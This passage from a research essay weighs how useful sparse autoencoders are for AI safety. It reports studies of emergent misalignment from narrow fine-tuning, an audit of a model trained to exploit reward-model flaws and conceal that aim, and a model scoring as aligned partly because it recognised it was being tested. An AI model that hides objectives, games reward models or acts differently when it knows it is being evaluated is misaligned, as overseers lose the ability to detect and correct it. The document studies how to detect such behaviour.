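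Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, separate latents that respond to a concept in the input from latents that promote it in the output. Few latents do both strongly. Discarding latents with little effect on the output made SAE steering two to three times as effective, which brought it close to methods that learn from labelled examples. Some earlier failures may therefore reflect a poor choice of latent. The usual labels are still a poor guide to which latent to choose, because they are based on inputs.

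### Persona latents

The best-known safety success for SAEs concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for SAE latents that became more active after such fine-tuning of GPT-4o and tested their effects by steering. One latent, which they called the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in fine-tuned models made their answers less misaligned.

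This is much stronger evidence than a label, because interventions in both directions had the predicted effect. The results also suggested that narrow training strengthens a kind of character the model had already learned to imitate, an explanation the researchers had not specified in advance.

The closest comparison without an SAE is *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), though the researchers and models were different. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found a direction by subtracting the average activations for aligned answers from those for misaligned ones. Removing this direction greatly reduced misalignment, even in models fine-tuned on other data. Controlling the behaviour therefore did not require an SAE. The SAE added a link between the behaviour and texts that made its origin easier to understand.

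### Auditing for a hidden objective

An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model can't train a probe to detect it. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model to exploit the known flaws of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without being told what was wrong. The three teams with access to its weights and training data uncovered the objective using SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not uncover the objective.

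The contest shows that SAEs can supply useful leads, but not how much they contributed, because the successful teams could also read the training data. A separate part of the study allowed a fairer comparison. Sam Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds training documents by their meaning without looking inside the model, was a good baseline. He concluded that training data were easier to understand this way than the researchers had realised, and that tasks on which interpretability beats simpler methods are rarer than they had thought.

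Searching the training data requires access to it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that can help without that access. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. On a benchmark that requires finding what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with this tool outperformed the baselines and sometimes succeeded without the training data. The tool uses text instead of a sparse dictionary, so SAEs are not the only way to look for unknown concepts in activations. Its descriptions need checking even when they are plausible, and in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 the researchers used independent methods to corroborate what the tool suggested.

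### Discovery or measurement?

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs do poorly when the researcher names a concept in advance and wants to detect or strengthen it, but do well when the researcher is trying to find the concept. For example, a researcher might ask what predicts clicks on news headlines or what a model represents while adding two numbers. Such concepts are "unknown" only in the sense that the researcher could not have specified them beforehand. "Surprise" is a familiar idea, but finding that it predicts clicks would still be a discovery.

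The argument fits most of the evidence above. A probe trained on labelled data can learn the distinction the researcher wants, while an SAE learns its latents without labels. But an SAE offers thousands of candidate features at once, and a wrong candidate does little harm if a researcher then tests it with new data or an intervention.

But SAEs should be compared with baselines for discovery as well as detection, and semantic search and linear probes have already matched some of the discoveries credited to SAEs. In the discussion with Marks, one participant compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which can suggest useful groupings without revealing the "true representational directions" of a model. The participant doubted that SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that require neither access to activations nor expensive training. Marks agreed with the comparison to clustering.

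Marks also objected to treating the probing results as a test of SAEs, because even a perfect dictionary might not give better probes. A classifier that uses a few clear concepts does not necessarily generalise better than one that uses the whole activation. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a useful method should capture concepts like harmful intent, and that a large gap suggests the SAEs did not find the right concepts. Both points can hold, since the probing results are good evidence against using these SAEs as detectors but much weaker evidence about whether their latents match what the model represents.

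A further objection is that the division between known and unknown concepts leaves out an important case, in which a researcher knows which concept matters but has no data that separate it from another. For example, if a human would believe every true answer in the training data, a probe trained on those data cannot show whether the model is tracking truth or human belief. Marks puts only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability in finding unexpected problems, and most of it in cases like this.

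Marks and colleagues tested such a case with short biographies, in which a classifier meant to predict profession could rely on gender instead. They removed latents that looked related to gender, without needing data in which gender and profession varied separately. Researchers later found that simply deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepts that this made the task a weaker demonstration but maintains that the approach could matter where no such simple fix exists. Another participant doubted that such cases would be common if researchers put comparable effort into collecting better data.

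### Assurance that a concept is absent

None of these successes justifies concluding that a model is not deceptive because its deception latent is inactive. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that splitting and absorption both mean that an inactive latent does not prove that information is absent. The concept might also be in the reconstruction error, as some of the information about harmful intent was, or the dictionary might never have included it. Better detection of known examples reduces the risk of missing deception but does not eliminate it.

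Linear probes have a similar limit. If a probe catches all of 3,000 independent test cases, we can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 0.1% of cases of the same kind. This bound does not cover forms of deception missing from the test set. Behavioural tests can also fail. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on existing tests, partly because it recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from its activations, the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. The edit only partly removed the awareness, so the true rate could be higher.

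Some researchers had hoped that SAEs would lead to what Marks calls "enumerative safety", an account of a model's computation complete and accurate enough to show that nothing dangerous is present. Large laboratories have since moved away from full decomposition as their main goal. Nanda and colleagues described such a change at Google DeepMind in December 2025. A year later, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's team had shifted towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

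Jack Lindsey's reasons are mainly practical. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so their written reasoning may reveal less. Recent incidents have also made it necessary to find out why models misbehaved. The team now concentrates on detecting misalignment that models do not state and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.
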